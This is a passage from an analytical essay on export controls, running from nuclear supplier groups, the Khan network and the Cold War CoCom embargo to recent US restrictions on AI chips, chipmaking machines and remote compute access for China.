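In 2008 the United States persuaded the NSG to exempt India from its rule requiring full-scope safeguards. India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's formation, could now import reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons. In return, India put more of its civilian reactors under inspection, and the United States gained a closer partner in Asia. McGoldrick considers the exemption damaging, but not the worst breach of the rule. Russia had already sold India fuel under an exception meant for reactor safety. China justified supplying new reactors to Pakistan by citing a 1991 framework agreement, under a clause that exempts contracts older than the rule. The NSG has no procedure for settling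 such disputes or for expelling a member.

Many developing countries see the group as a cartel that withholds technology the NPT entitles them to. China, a member of the group, sponsored UN resolutions that addressed this complaint in 2021, 2022 and 2024. The group replies that its members have refused listed items to only a few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals concerned countries with uninspected nuclear programmes.

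### Missiles and chemicals

Similar groups exist for other weapons. In 1987 seven Western governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), whose members agree to refuse nearly all sales of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

Its best-known success was against the Condor II, a solid-fuel missile with a planned range of about 1,000 kilometres. Argentina and Egypt were developing it in the 1980s with Iraqi money and help from European companies. Western governments began to cut off the companies' exports, and in 1988 the United States arrested an Egyptian-born rocket engineer in California who was trying to ship missile materials to Egypt. Egypt withdrew soon afterwards, and Argentina cancelled the project in the early 1990s, before the missile entered service.

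Solid-fuel missiles of this size needed materials and skills that few companies had, so refusals to supply them hurt the project. But Argentina was also short of money, and its new president wanted good relations with Washington, so the export controls alone don't explain the outcome. Iraq got longer-range missiles another way, by modifying ones it had bought from the Soviet Union, and fired them at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991.

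Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime is seen as serving the "haves" against the "have-nots", a perception that *Limiting the proliferation of WMD means of delivery* (2022) calls a birth defect.

The Australia Group does the same work for chemical and biological weapons. It first met in 1985, after UN investigators had confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had made them partly from chemicals bought in the West. Many of these chemicals also have harmless uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and ballpoint ink. A chemical weapons programme consumes such ingredients by the ton, so cutting off supplies disrupts it even after it has begun, whereas a centrifuge plant can keep using its frequency converters long after the supplier realises it should not have sold them.

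### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, the European enrichment company. He had access to centrifuge designs and helped to translate some of them. In 1974 he passed designs to Pakistan, and in 1975 he went home, where he soon took charge of the enrichment programme. He also knew who Urenco's suppliers were, which probably helped Pakistan as much as the designs did. By 1977 he was ordering parts from them across Europe. Most of what he bought was dual-use and therefore not on any export control list.

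In the 1980s Khan began to sell as well as buy. Pakistan was replacing its first centrifuge model with a better one and had old machines and parts to spare. Iran bought drawings and parts in 1987 and more in the 1990s. North Korea received centrifuges too, and Libya became a customer in 1997. Khan later said he had acted without his government's approval. Many specialists doubt this, particularly for North Korea, because the army guarded his laboratory.

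Libya's order was the largest. It wanted a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges of the newer type, far more than Khan could take from Pakistan's stocks, so the network had the parts made elsewhere:

- In Dubai, a Sri Lankan businessman, B. S. A. Tahir, took orders, handled money and relabelled shipments.
- A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge components under the eye of a Swiss engineer. The company that owned it said it had believed that the parts were for the oil and gas industry.
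- A South African engineering firm built the pipework that feeds uranium gas into the centrifuges and draws it out.
- Workshops in Turkey put together motors and frequency converters, using parts from Europe.

This arrangement got around nearly every step of the licensing procedure. Each workshop made only some of the parts, and none assembled a centrifuge. The stated end users, in Dubai, were false. Malaysia belonged to no supplier group and had no comprehensive law on exporting dual-use goods, so the factory there didn't need to deceive any licensing official. Libya also received drawings of a nuclear weapon.

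American and British intelligence had found sources inside the network. In October 2003 they learned that a German-owned ship, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. At their request, the owner diverted it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers of Malaysian-made components. They missed another container, which reached Libya a few months later. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, after secret talks that had begun before the seizure. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television, and the president pardoned him the next day.

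Informers and a cooperative shipowner stopped the delivery. Export licensing had failed to stop the network for about two decades. The UN Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have export controls. By 2015, 79 UN members had adopted nuclear control lists. President Bush also proposed that NSG members stop selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that didn't already have them. McGoldrick points out that this proposal was aimed at the wrong sellers, because no NSG member had sold such a plant to one of those countries since the 1970s.

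The network's customers had very different results. Iran based its first enrichment plant on Khan's older centrifuge design. Libya spent years and tens of millions of dollars but built only a few small test assemblies and left most of its purchases in their crates.

### Whether controls buy time

Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko, in *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls*, note that goods imported for peaceful purposes played a prominent part in the known cases of proliferation, and call all these cases failures of export control. They are right about the cases, but looking only at countries that got past the controls reveals little about how many were delayed or gave up.

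*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) makes the strongest case against controls. Kemp, a physicist, studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, drawing also on declassified American and British studies and, as he told MIT News in *3 Questions*, interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concludes that almost any state can now make a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or any material that exporters could withhold. The necessary tools, which were advanced in the 1950s, are now ordinary. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, and most of them, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Kemp therefore wants governments to address the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

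This shows that a determined state with competent engineers can do without imports, but not that every state is competent. Kemp himself names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries whose own institutions held them back, and he accepts that technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse. Italy and Sweden also had far more industry to draw on than Libya did. And a state that has built a working centrifuge still has more work to do before it has a plant with thousands of them.

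Pakistan, Iran and Libya all chose to buy centrifuge technology, which also counts against the claim that it was easy to develop at home. But they may have made an expensive mistake, because officials who have never built a centrifuge can easily believe that a stolen European design must be quicker.

Lisa Langdon Koch's *Frustration and Delay* (2019) is more favourable to controls, arguing that they have delayed nuclear programmes by years. Kemp and Koch can both be right, since he asks what states could have done and she asks what happened to them. Each refusal by a supplier delays a programme that depends on foreign parts but has little effect on one that sticks to a simple design. The delay therefore depends heavily on the builder's choice of design, and controls may cause less delay as more builders learn from Pakistan's slow progress with its stolen design. The effect of refusals is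 hard to isolate in Koch's approach, as in all historical estimates of delay, because bad management or lack of money may also have slowed a programme.

Eliza Gheorghe, in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), looks at the sellers. When many countries sell nuclear technology, each fears losing the contract to a rival, and the buyer can hold out for weaker conditions. A buyer with ten possible suppliers who plays off four at a time has 210 different combinations to choose from. McGoldrick describes Argentina and Brazil doing this after 1978, when they gave their contracts to suppliers that did not insist on full-scope safeguards. Only the great powers can restrain such competition, Gheorghe argues, and they manage it best when one of them dominates or when their rivalry is mild. She compares three periods:

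| Period | Relations among the great powers | States that acquired nuclear weapons | Rate per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two superpowers, intense rivalry | 7 | 2.3 |
| 1975–90 | Two superpowers, better relations | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1991–2014 | The United States dominant | 1 | 0.4 |

The pattern fits the theory, but there are only ten cases, and other things changed over the same years. The NPT came into force in 1970, and by then the richest and most motivated states had mostly built their bombs, which left fewer and poorer candidates. The first seven cases also include the United States, which got its bomb before there was a nuclear market. If Gheorghe is right, renewed rivalry among several great powers should weaken the controls and lead to more nuclear states.

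Whether civilian nuclear aid spreads weapons depends largely on the kind of aid. Matthew Kroenig studied sensitive help, such as enrichment plants and bomb designs. At a discussion hosted by Carnegie (2010), he argued that states are especially worrying suppliers because they have expertise and can get round export controls. Matthew Fuhrmann argues in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that ordinary civilian cooperation raises the risk as well. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* conflicts with this less than it appears to. India's plutonium came from a research reactor without safeguards, which is very different from an inspected power station. All such studies face a selection effect, because governments that already want a bomb seek sensitive help.

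Controls may also have harmful side effects that don't appear in a count of delayed programmes. Daniel Salisbury examines these in a chapter of *Atomic Backfires* (2025), edited by Herzog, Arceneaux and Petrovics. According to Stephen Herzog's summary of the chapter in the Belfer Center's *Why Do Nuclear Policies Backfire?*, controls can push a government to make parts at home, get better at smuggling and turn to less scrupulous suppliers. Broad restrictions can also drive possible American partners towards Russia and China. These side effects are plausible, and the Khan network is an example of better smuggling, but that doesn't show that they outweigh the time gained. A government that has to learn to make its own parts is usually slower at first, even if it ends up harder to stop.

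North Korea has built nuclear weapons and long-range missiles despite decades of controls, yet it still depends on foreign technology for them, as Salisbury (2024) reports in *Shopping For Mass Destruction*. Its buyers have to place orders abroad, and those orders reveal information about its weapons programs. Britain worked out from Pakistan's orders for inverters that Pakistan was building a centrifuge plant. If controls had already pushed Pakistan into making its own inverters, Britain would have had no order to notice.

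## The Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and within months the United States and its allies had begun to organise an embargo on strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. The supplier groups, by contrast, tried to keep weapons from states that didn't have them. The allies ran the embargo until 1994 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which met in Paris. By the end its members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland.

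The embargo was meant to keep Western weapons better than Soviet ones. In a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1987), President Reagan described CoCom as protecting the West's "qualitative technology edge". Controls meant to delay a country's first bomb stop delaying it once the country has one, even one of 1945 design. But a superpower that gets every new computer eight years late stays eight years behind for as long as the delay lasts, because its rivals keep improving theirs. The embargo could therefore let through a good deal of old equipment without failing, but it had no natural end, and CoCom had to keep updating its lists to cover new technology.

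### How the committee worked

CoCom was a gentlemen's agreement rather than a treaty, because some governments didn't want to draw attention to their trade discrimination against the Soviet bloc (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025, *Hard Then, Harder Now*). Diplomats and technical specialists negotiated lists of goods to withhold, such as computers, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment. The early lists even included typewriters (Galeev and Sastry, *The Cold War History of Export Controls*).

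Each government then licensed exports under its own law, and the committee depended on national officials to catch violators. Only the United States also controlled re-exports, so a French company needed American permission to re-export certain American goods.

A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask the others for an exception, on the grounds that the item had lost its military importance or was unlikely to have a military use. During the détente of the 1970s, when relations between the blocs eased, exceptions ran into the thousands each year, and the United States asked for many of them. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped it improve the guidance of its ballistic missiles. Other members saw little reason to be stricter than the United States.

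For a time, China faced stricter controls than the Soviet bloc. After it entered the Korean War, the United States and its allies set up a parallel committee, ChinCom, in 1952, with a longer list of banned goods. Galeev and Sastry describe ChinCom as a punishment for Korea, since nobody yet saw China as a technological rival. The extra restrictions were weak because the Soviet Union, China's ally, could buy goods that were banned only for China and send them on. Japan and Britain wanted to trade with China and disliked the restrictions, which the members dropped in 1957.

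### Why the lists grew

CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow embargo of goods with clear military value. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the embargo couldn't stay narrow, partly because almost any advanced industry helps an army. In 1976 a Pentagon panel led by Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments recommended controlling the know-how behind products, since a country that has learned to make computers no longer needs to buy them. By the panel's reasoning, very little was safe to sell. It worried even about computers in ordinary offices, because they would increase the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to use advanced technology.

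Foreign crises and domestic politics also made officials reluctant to take anything off the embargo list. Western companies had supplied more than $1.5 billion of equipment and technology for the Kama truck plant, supposedly a civilian project, and members of Congress were outraged when Soviet soldiers used its trucks in Afghanistan. In the 1980s the Pentagon still insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

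The worst quarrel among the allies began in 1981, when Poland's government declared martial law. The United States imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and extended them to European companies that were using American technology to build a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, whose government was usually close to Reagan's, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts. The quarrel was this serious even though trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most a tenth of the CoCom members' trade.

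### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Submarines need to be quiet, and a smoothly cut propeller makes less noise. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the Soviet Union looked in Japan in 1980 for machines that could cut such propellers. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports that a Soviet trade organisation with KGB connections approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with a Moscow office. Wako Koeki then approached Toshiba Machine, in which Toshiba Corporation owned just over half the shares.

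Toshiba Machine had refused earlier Soviet requests, but it reconsidered after learning that French companies were selling the Soviet Union similar equipment in violation of CoCom's rules. The French government later defended the sales, saying that the machines were only slightly above the permitted limits, that détente had been in fashion and that CoCom "did not work very well".

In April 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each stood two storeys high, weighed about 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller nine metres across. Their computers could control movement along nine axes at once, so the machines could cut complicated curves. CoCom banned exports of machines with three or more axes, so Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model to a civilian plant in Leningrad. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker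 owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers and software and told its own government that they would run simpler machines. Both governments approved the exports.

Two of the machines were in place at a Leningrad shipyard by December 1983, and the others followed. In another deal, in April 1983, Toshiba Machine sold four five-axis machines for $10.7 million. Most smugglers sent their goods through a third country, but Toshiba Machine only had to describe these falsely as drilling machines on the licence application.

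Two accounts describe how the sale came to light, and both may be true. In one, an employee of Wako Koeki tried to blackmail the companies and eventually contacted CoCom. In the other, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and connected this with other evidence. American officials first confronted Japan in 1986, according to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's memoir of the affair. Japan denied the allegations, and did so again that December, relying on information from Toshiba. Norway admitted its part in early 1987 and Japan by that July.

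Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives, but only for supplying parts and software, because the three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had run out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

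A member of the US Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in public, and in August 1988 Congress passed sanctions against the companies. The Reagan administration had opposed the sanctions, preferring to work with Japan and Norway on better controls. The CIA officer recalls that everyone used the intelligence for their own ends. Defense officials leaked it to argue for more spending on submarines, and some in Congress used it to stoke anger at Japan over the trade deficit.

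Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to be of much use. Toshiba's share of the blame is also unclear. Toshiba Machine had sold the Soviet Union eight milling machines, but Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold it 140 with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

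### The Soviet shopping list

Much of what is known about how the Soviet Union evaded the embargo comes from the Farewell documents, which an engineer in the KGB's technology branch passed to the West. Lind and Mastanduno name them as a basis for the Pentagon's public account, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). American officials also learned from the documents which faulty goods the Soviet Union might be induced to take.

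Soviet weapons designers listed what they wanted from the West. The Military Industrial Commission approved the requests, funded each one and assigned it to one or more collectors. These included the KGB, military intelligence, Eastern European spy services, the trade ministry and scientific organisations. The industries that received the material later reported how much work it had saved them.

One request was for a memory-chip tester made by the American company Fairchild. The collectors obtained one, and Soviet engineers copied its design, saving several hundred man-years of work. Other engineers copied Intel's 8080A processor as the KR580IK80A. The Bucy panel had wanted to shift controls from products to know-how, but the Soviet requests suggest that products needed controls too. Most requests were for hardware, because engineers could learn the design by taking a sample apart.

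A separate programme bought factory equipment in bulk through dealers. Richard Mueller, a West German, at one time had more than 75 companies in six countries for this purpose. In late 1983 he tried to ship seven large American VAX computers to the Soviet Union through South Africa and West Germany, but Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment. Over about ten years the Soviet Union still acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment.

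Much of the rest required no smuggling. The collectors sent home roughly 100,000 documents a year, about 90% of them unclassified. They included NASA studies, which helped Soviet engineers develop a space shuttle very similar to the American one.

### How large the lead was

In 1982 the CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, said that about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through the Soviet intelligence services. The agency's written report that April, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), described the share only as an "overwhelming majority". In 1985 the Pentagon's account, drawing on Soviet records of fulfilled requests, credited Soviet and Eastern European intelligence with 60 to 70% of everything collected and about 90% of the most important items.

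These percentages show only how the Soviet Union obtained what it did. They don't measure what it wanted and never received, or how late the goods arrived, so they don't prove that the embargo failed, although they are often taken as proof. McMahon's figure also included material that intelligence officers had gathered openly. If spies obtained a large share, that may even mean that the embargo had blocked easier ways of getting the technology.

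Collectors met only about a third of the requests each year, in whole or in part. The Pentagon took this as a strong sign that Western controls and security had some effect. But the collectors kept trying to fill the remaining requests, so some of the goods were only delayed.

Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort, wrote in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead in electronics of about two to five years. In 1985 the Pentagon estimated that the Western lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s but had fallen to four to six. It attributed the change largely to Soviet purchases of chipmaking equipment.

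The two estimates conflict. If the lead shrank steadily from about 11 years in 1975 to five in 1985, it was still about nine years in 1978, nearly double Mountain's highest figure. Perhaps they measured different things, since electronics is a broader field than microelectronics, and a lead in the laboratory isn't the same as a lead in mass production. The Pentagon gave no method for its numbers. It also had an interest in both results, because its official was defending the controls in 1978 and it wanted them tightened in 1985.

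If the 1985 figures are right, Soviet chipmakers matched about sixteen years of Western progress in ten years. Copying makes that pace possible, but only up to a point. The Pentagon expected the gap to widen again because engineers copying the next generation of chips would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and master harder manufacturing steps.

Soviet industries also estimated the time they had saved. Western material helped about 5,000 military research projects a year in the early 1980s, and it shortened or eliminated research stages in 27% of them, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). In one case, designers thought that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved them five years on a radar. Soviet managers had reason to exaggerate such savings. The Pentagon also found that the time needed to field an advanced weapon had stayed about the same despite the shorter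 research. The Soviet Union seems to have used Western technology mainly to build better weapons on the old schedule, so the years saved in research overstate how much sooner its forces got new equipment.

### The embargo or the Soviet economy

Lind and Mastanduno accept that the controls may have complicated Soviet efforts, but they think the Soviet economy did more to hold the country back. Soviet factory managers had to meet production quotas, and installing new technology put the quota at risk. Even when factories bought Western equipment legally, they often struggled to use it. At one chemical plant, managers made the British suppliers rewrite the instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three turns counterclockwise. Soviet archives also show state bodies competing for the same equipment. Galeev and Sastry describe one IBM computer that a truck factory, military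 plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all wanted.

The Pentagon's 1985 account, by contrast, found the Soviet Union much better at absorbing Western technology than anyone had believed. Both views can be partly right. Military industries got priority for money, equipment and talented engineers, and Lind and Mastanduno agree that these industries were reasonably good at innovation. The Soviet Union was bad at spreading new technology through the rest of the economy. The relative strength of the military industries weakens the case against CoCom a little, because the embargo's main target was the military.

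The embargo may also have contributed to poor absorption. A smuggled machine usually arrives without the maker's engineers, training or spare parts. The Leningrad shipyard was an exception, because its purchase from Kongsberg came with a five-year service agreement. Still, the trouble at the chemical plant shows that the Soviet Union had difficulties even when the suppliers were there to help.

The economist Philip Hanson, whose 1981 book Lind and Mastanduno treat as the authoritative study, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped to delay them. He reached this conclusion before the Farewell documents revealed the scale of the leaks. Galeev and Sastry, who know about the leaks, are more positive and write that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". The West stayed ahead in computing throughout the Cold War, but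 it would probably have done so without an embargo, though perhaps by less, because its economy was more inventive.

Evading the embargo cost the Soviet Union money. The Military Industrial Commission reserved about half a billion rubles a year for buying Western samples and documents. Soviet industries reported that part of this material saved them roughly 400 million rubles in 1980. So there is decent evidence that the embargo made Soviet weapons more expensive and some of them worse, but no reliable figure for how many years it gained. The Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades despite the embargo.

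### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom's members disbanded it in 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was founded in 1996 and has 42 member states. They share a control list of conventional weapons and dual-use goods and inform each other about their exports. Each member decides for itself whether to sell an item on the list, whereas a CoCom member was supposed to ask the others first.

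The Wassenaar Arrangement is also not directed at any particular country. This caused little trouble in the 1990s, when most members were worried about countries such as Iran and North Korea. But Lind and Mastanduno report that Russia, which is a member, obstructed updates to the control list and used the shared information for intelligence purposes as its relations with the West worsened. China never joined, and the members haven't agreed to treat it as a target. The most advanced chipmaking machines are on the control list, but no member has to withhold them from China, so the United States has had to negotiate its current controls with individual allies.

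## Controls on AI chips, chipmaking machines and models

Since 2022 the United States has tried to limit China's supply of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and of the machines that make those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the US Commerce Department, says in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that advanced models could help an adversary design weapons, spy and carry out cyberattacks.

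These controls are more like the Cold War embargo than like the effort to stop a country from building its first nuclear bomb. China already has capable AI models, and the United States wants to keep its own models ahead.

### Why chips are a chokepoint

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train large models, and AMD is its main American rival. Both rely on a single manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, for their best chips.

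TSMC prints circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, which use light to project a shrunken image of the pattern. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), compared with 193 nanometres in older machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes extreme ultraviolet machines, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China.

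An older chipmaking machine can print fairly fine patterns if the factory exposes the same layer several times. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes AI chips for Huawei this way. The extra steps take time, and each one could spoil the chip.

A Chinese AI company that can't get Nvidia's chips can buy Chinese ones, so the United States also restricts exports of chipmaking machines to slow China's chip production.

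The number of chips that AI companies need also makes the controls more effective. The builders of a first atomic bomb could manage with a single stock of uranium, but an AI company needs thousands of chips, often tens of thousands, and has to replace them every few years to keep up with its competitors. Smuggling can therefore reduce the shortage but not end it.

### Thresholds and redesigned chips

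Restrictions on Nvidia's best chips began in August 2022, and general rules followed on 7 October. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* calls the October rules the biggest shift in decades in American policy on technology exports to China.

The rules distinguish advanced chips from ordinary ones mainly by "total processing performance", which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, for several years the standard chip for training large models, does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

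In October 2022 a chip came under control if it scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition was there because training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging results. Nvidia responded by slowing down the data link and leaving the rest of the chip nearly as it was:

| Nvidia chip | Score | Data link (gigabytes per second) | Position for sales to China |
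|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | Controlled from 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | Designed to comply; banned October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Controlled from 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Designed to comply; banned October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | Designed to comply; licence required from April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | Licences available case by case from January 2026 |

The H800 could calculate as fast as the chip it replaced. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2,000 H800s to train V3, a model that surprised many American observers.

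A year after the first rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) announced tighter ones. The new rules restricted the A800 and H800 by dropping the condition about the data link, and also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

Nvidia then designed the H20, with about 15% of the H100's score but faster memory. Training depends mostly on calculating speed, but running a finished model depends heavily on memory, so the H20 was better than its score suggested. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States required licences for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

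The nuclear suppliers' threshold for frequency converters has the same weakness, but chip designers can avoid a threshold even more easily than smugglers can, because they can design a new product to fall outside the published limit.

### Foreign factories and barred companies

The United States applies its export law to some foreign-made chips through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, an item made abroad can need an American licence if its maker used American technology or equipment, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. The rule can therefore cover a chip that a Chinese company designs and a Taiwanese factory makes, which would ordinarily fall outside American export law.

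The bureau combines this rule with its Entity List, which names companies that exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods. In October 2023 it listed two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries. From then on, any factory making chips for them needed an American licence, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains.

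In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued new rules aimed at China's own chip factories. Its *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) describes the rules as a way to impair production of chips for weapons and AI. They extended American controls to more foreign-made goods, including chipmaking machines, and to the fast memory that AI chips need. The bureau also added 140 entities to its Entity List, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security Issues Export Controls*.

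CoCom's members had to agree on what to withhold. The foreign direct product rule lets the United States act without such agreement, but using it can cause quarrels with allies like the one Lind and Mastanduno describe over the Soviet gas pipeline. The December 2024 rules avoided such a quarrel by exempting Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls on chipmaking machines.

A list of barred companies works only if chip factories know who their customers are. Huawei has been on the list since 2019, yet SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that a stockpile of chips made by TSMC sustained Huawei's AI chip production through 2024 and 2025. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security told factories to check their customers more carefully and added 16 entities to the list, including Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer it accused of acting for Beijing.

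### The global rule and the return of licensed sales

By then Chinese buyers could also get chips through third countries. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The rule exempted close allies and capped exports to most other countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts the cap for each country at a total score of 790 million for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

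Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. A few days before the deadline, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally replace it until November 2026. In the meantime, companies in Singapore and many other countries could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers.

Policy on direct sales changed even more often. The United States restricted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. China then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, whose score is more than six times the H20's. The US government would take 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

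The terms are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse a licence for such chips. They now decide case by case if the chip scores under 21,000 and the exporter shows, among other things, that:

- the sale won't delay any order from an American customer;
- total shipments of that chip to China won't exceed half of what American customers have received;
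- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips;
- the Chinese buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The cap of one half shows that the aim had moved from keeping this class of chip away from China to making sure that the United States has more of them than China does.

From December 2025 to May 2026 the administration approved sales of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* reports that the Pentagon has identified some of the buyers as having ties to the Chinese military.

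Far fewer chips may have arrived than were approved. In August 2026 Nvidia said its revenue from selling chips to Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. But Infobae, relaying CNN, reports $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the company's latest quarter, before it stopped shipping to China in November. Both reports can be true if the sales came after the August statement. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

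### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use chips outside China by renting computing power in a foreign data centre, sending its data there and getting the trained model back over the internet. In Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data centre capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. Renting computing power abroad was generally legal until November 2026.

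The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers these rentals. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence for advanced chips if it will give companies based in China, or in about 20 other countries, access to a total score of more than 12 million, equivalent to about 750 H100s. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the rule can also apply to chips already installed, if the owner later starts renting them to such customers. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

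Sellers must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers, because a Chinese company could otherwise rent through an intermediary. The company could also try to split its rentals, for example by renting 700 chips in each of twenty places. The rule counts data centres together if they share work, which should make it hard to train one large model this way. Splitting rentals may still work for running many copies of a finished model, because the copies don't need to share work.

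The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report what they ship. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

The United States has more control over rented chips than smuggled ones, because American officials can order a data centre in Johor to end a lease but can't recover a chip from Shenzhen.

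### How many chips reached China

Smuggling grew as the rules tightened. Gregory Allen, a technology analyst who used to work on AI at the Pentagon, told Congress in his *Written Testimony* that there is no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but that large operations were under way by early 2024. He also said that smugglers prepared for inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers already in China and sticking them on other machines.

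Prosecutors allege a similar trick in the largest case so far. In March 2026 they charged three people associated with the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. On paper, the servers allegedly went to a company in Bangkok. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that the accused allegedly peeled labels off real servers with a hair dryer and put them on dummies for inspectors to find. Officials say Nvidia should have noticed that the Bangkok company had nowhere to put so many servers. Nvidia answers that a start-up with ambitious plans is not in itself suspicious.

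Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. American authorities are investigating whether the company diverted chips to China, and Singapore is investigating alleged false declarations about servers, but neither has proved its case. The United States put Megaspeed on its list of barred companies in late November 2026, more than a year after Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company.

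Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods:

1. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. It discounts the weaker allegations, then scales up the rest on the assumption that about a quarter of all smuggling comes to light. This gives about 530,000.
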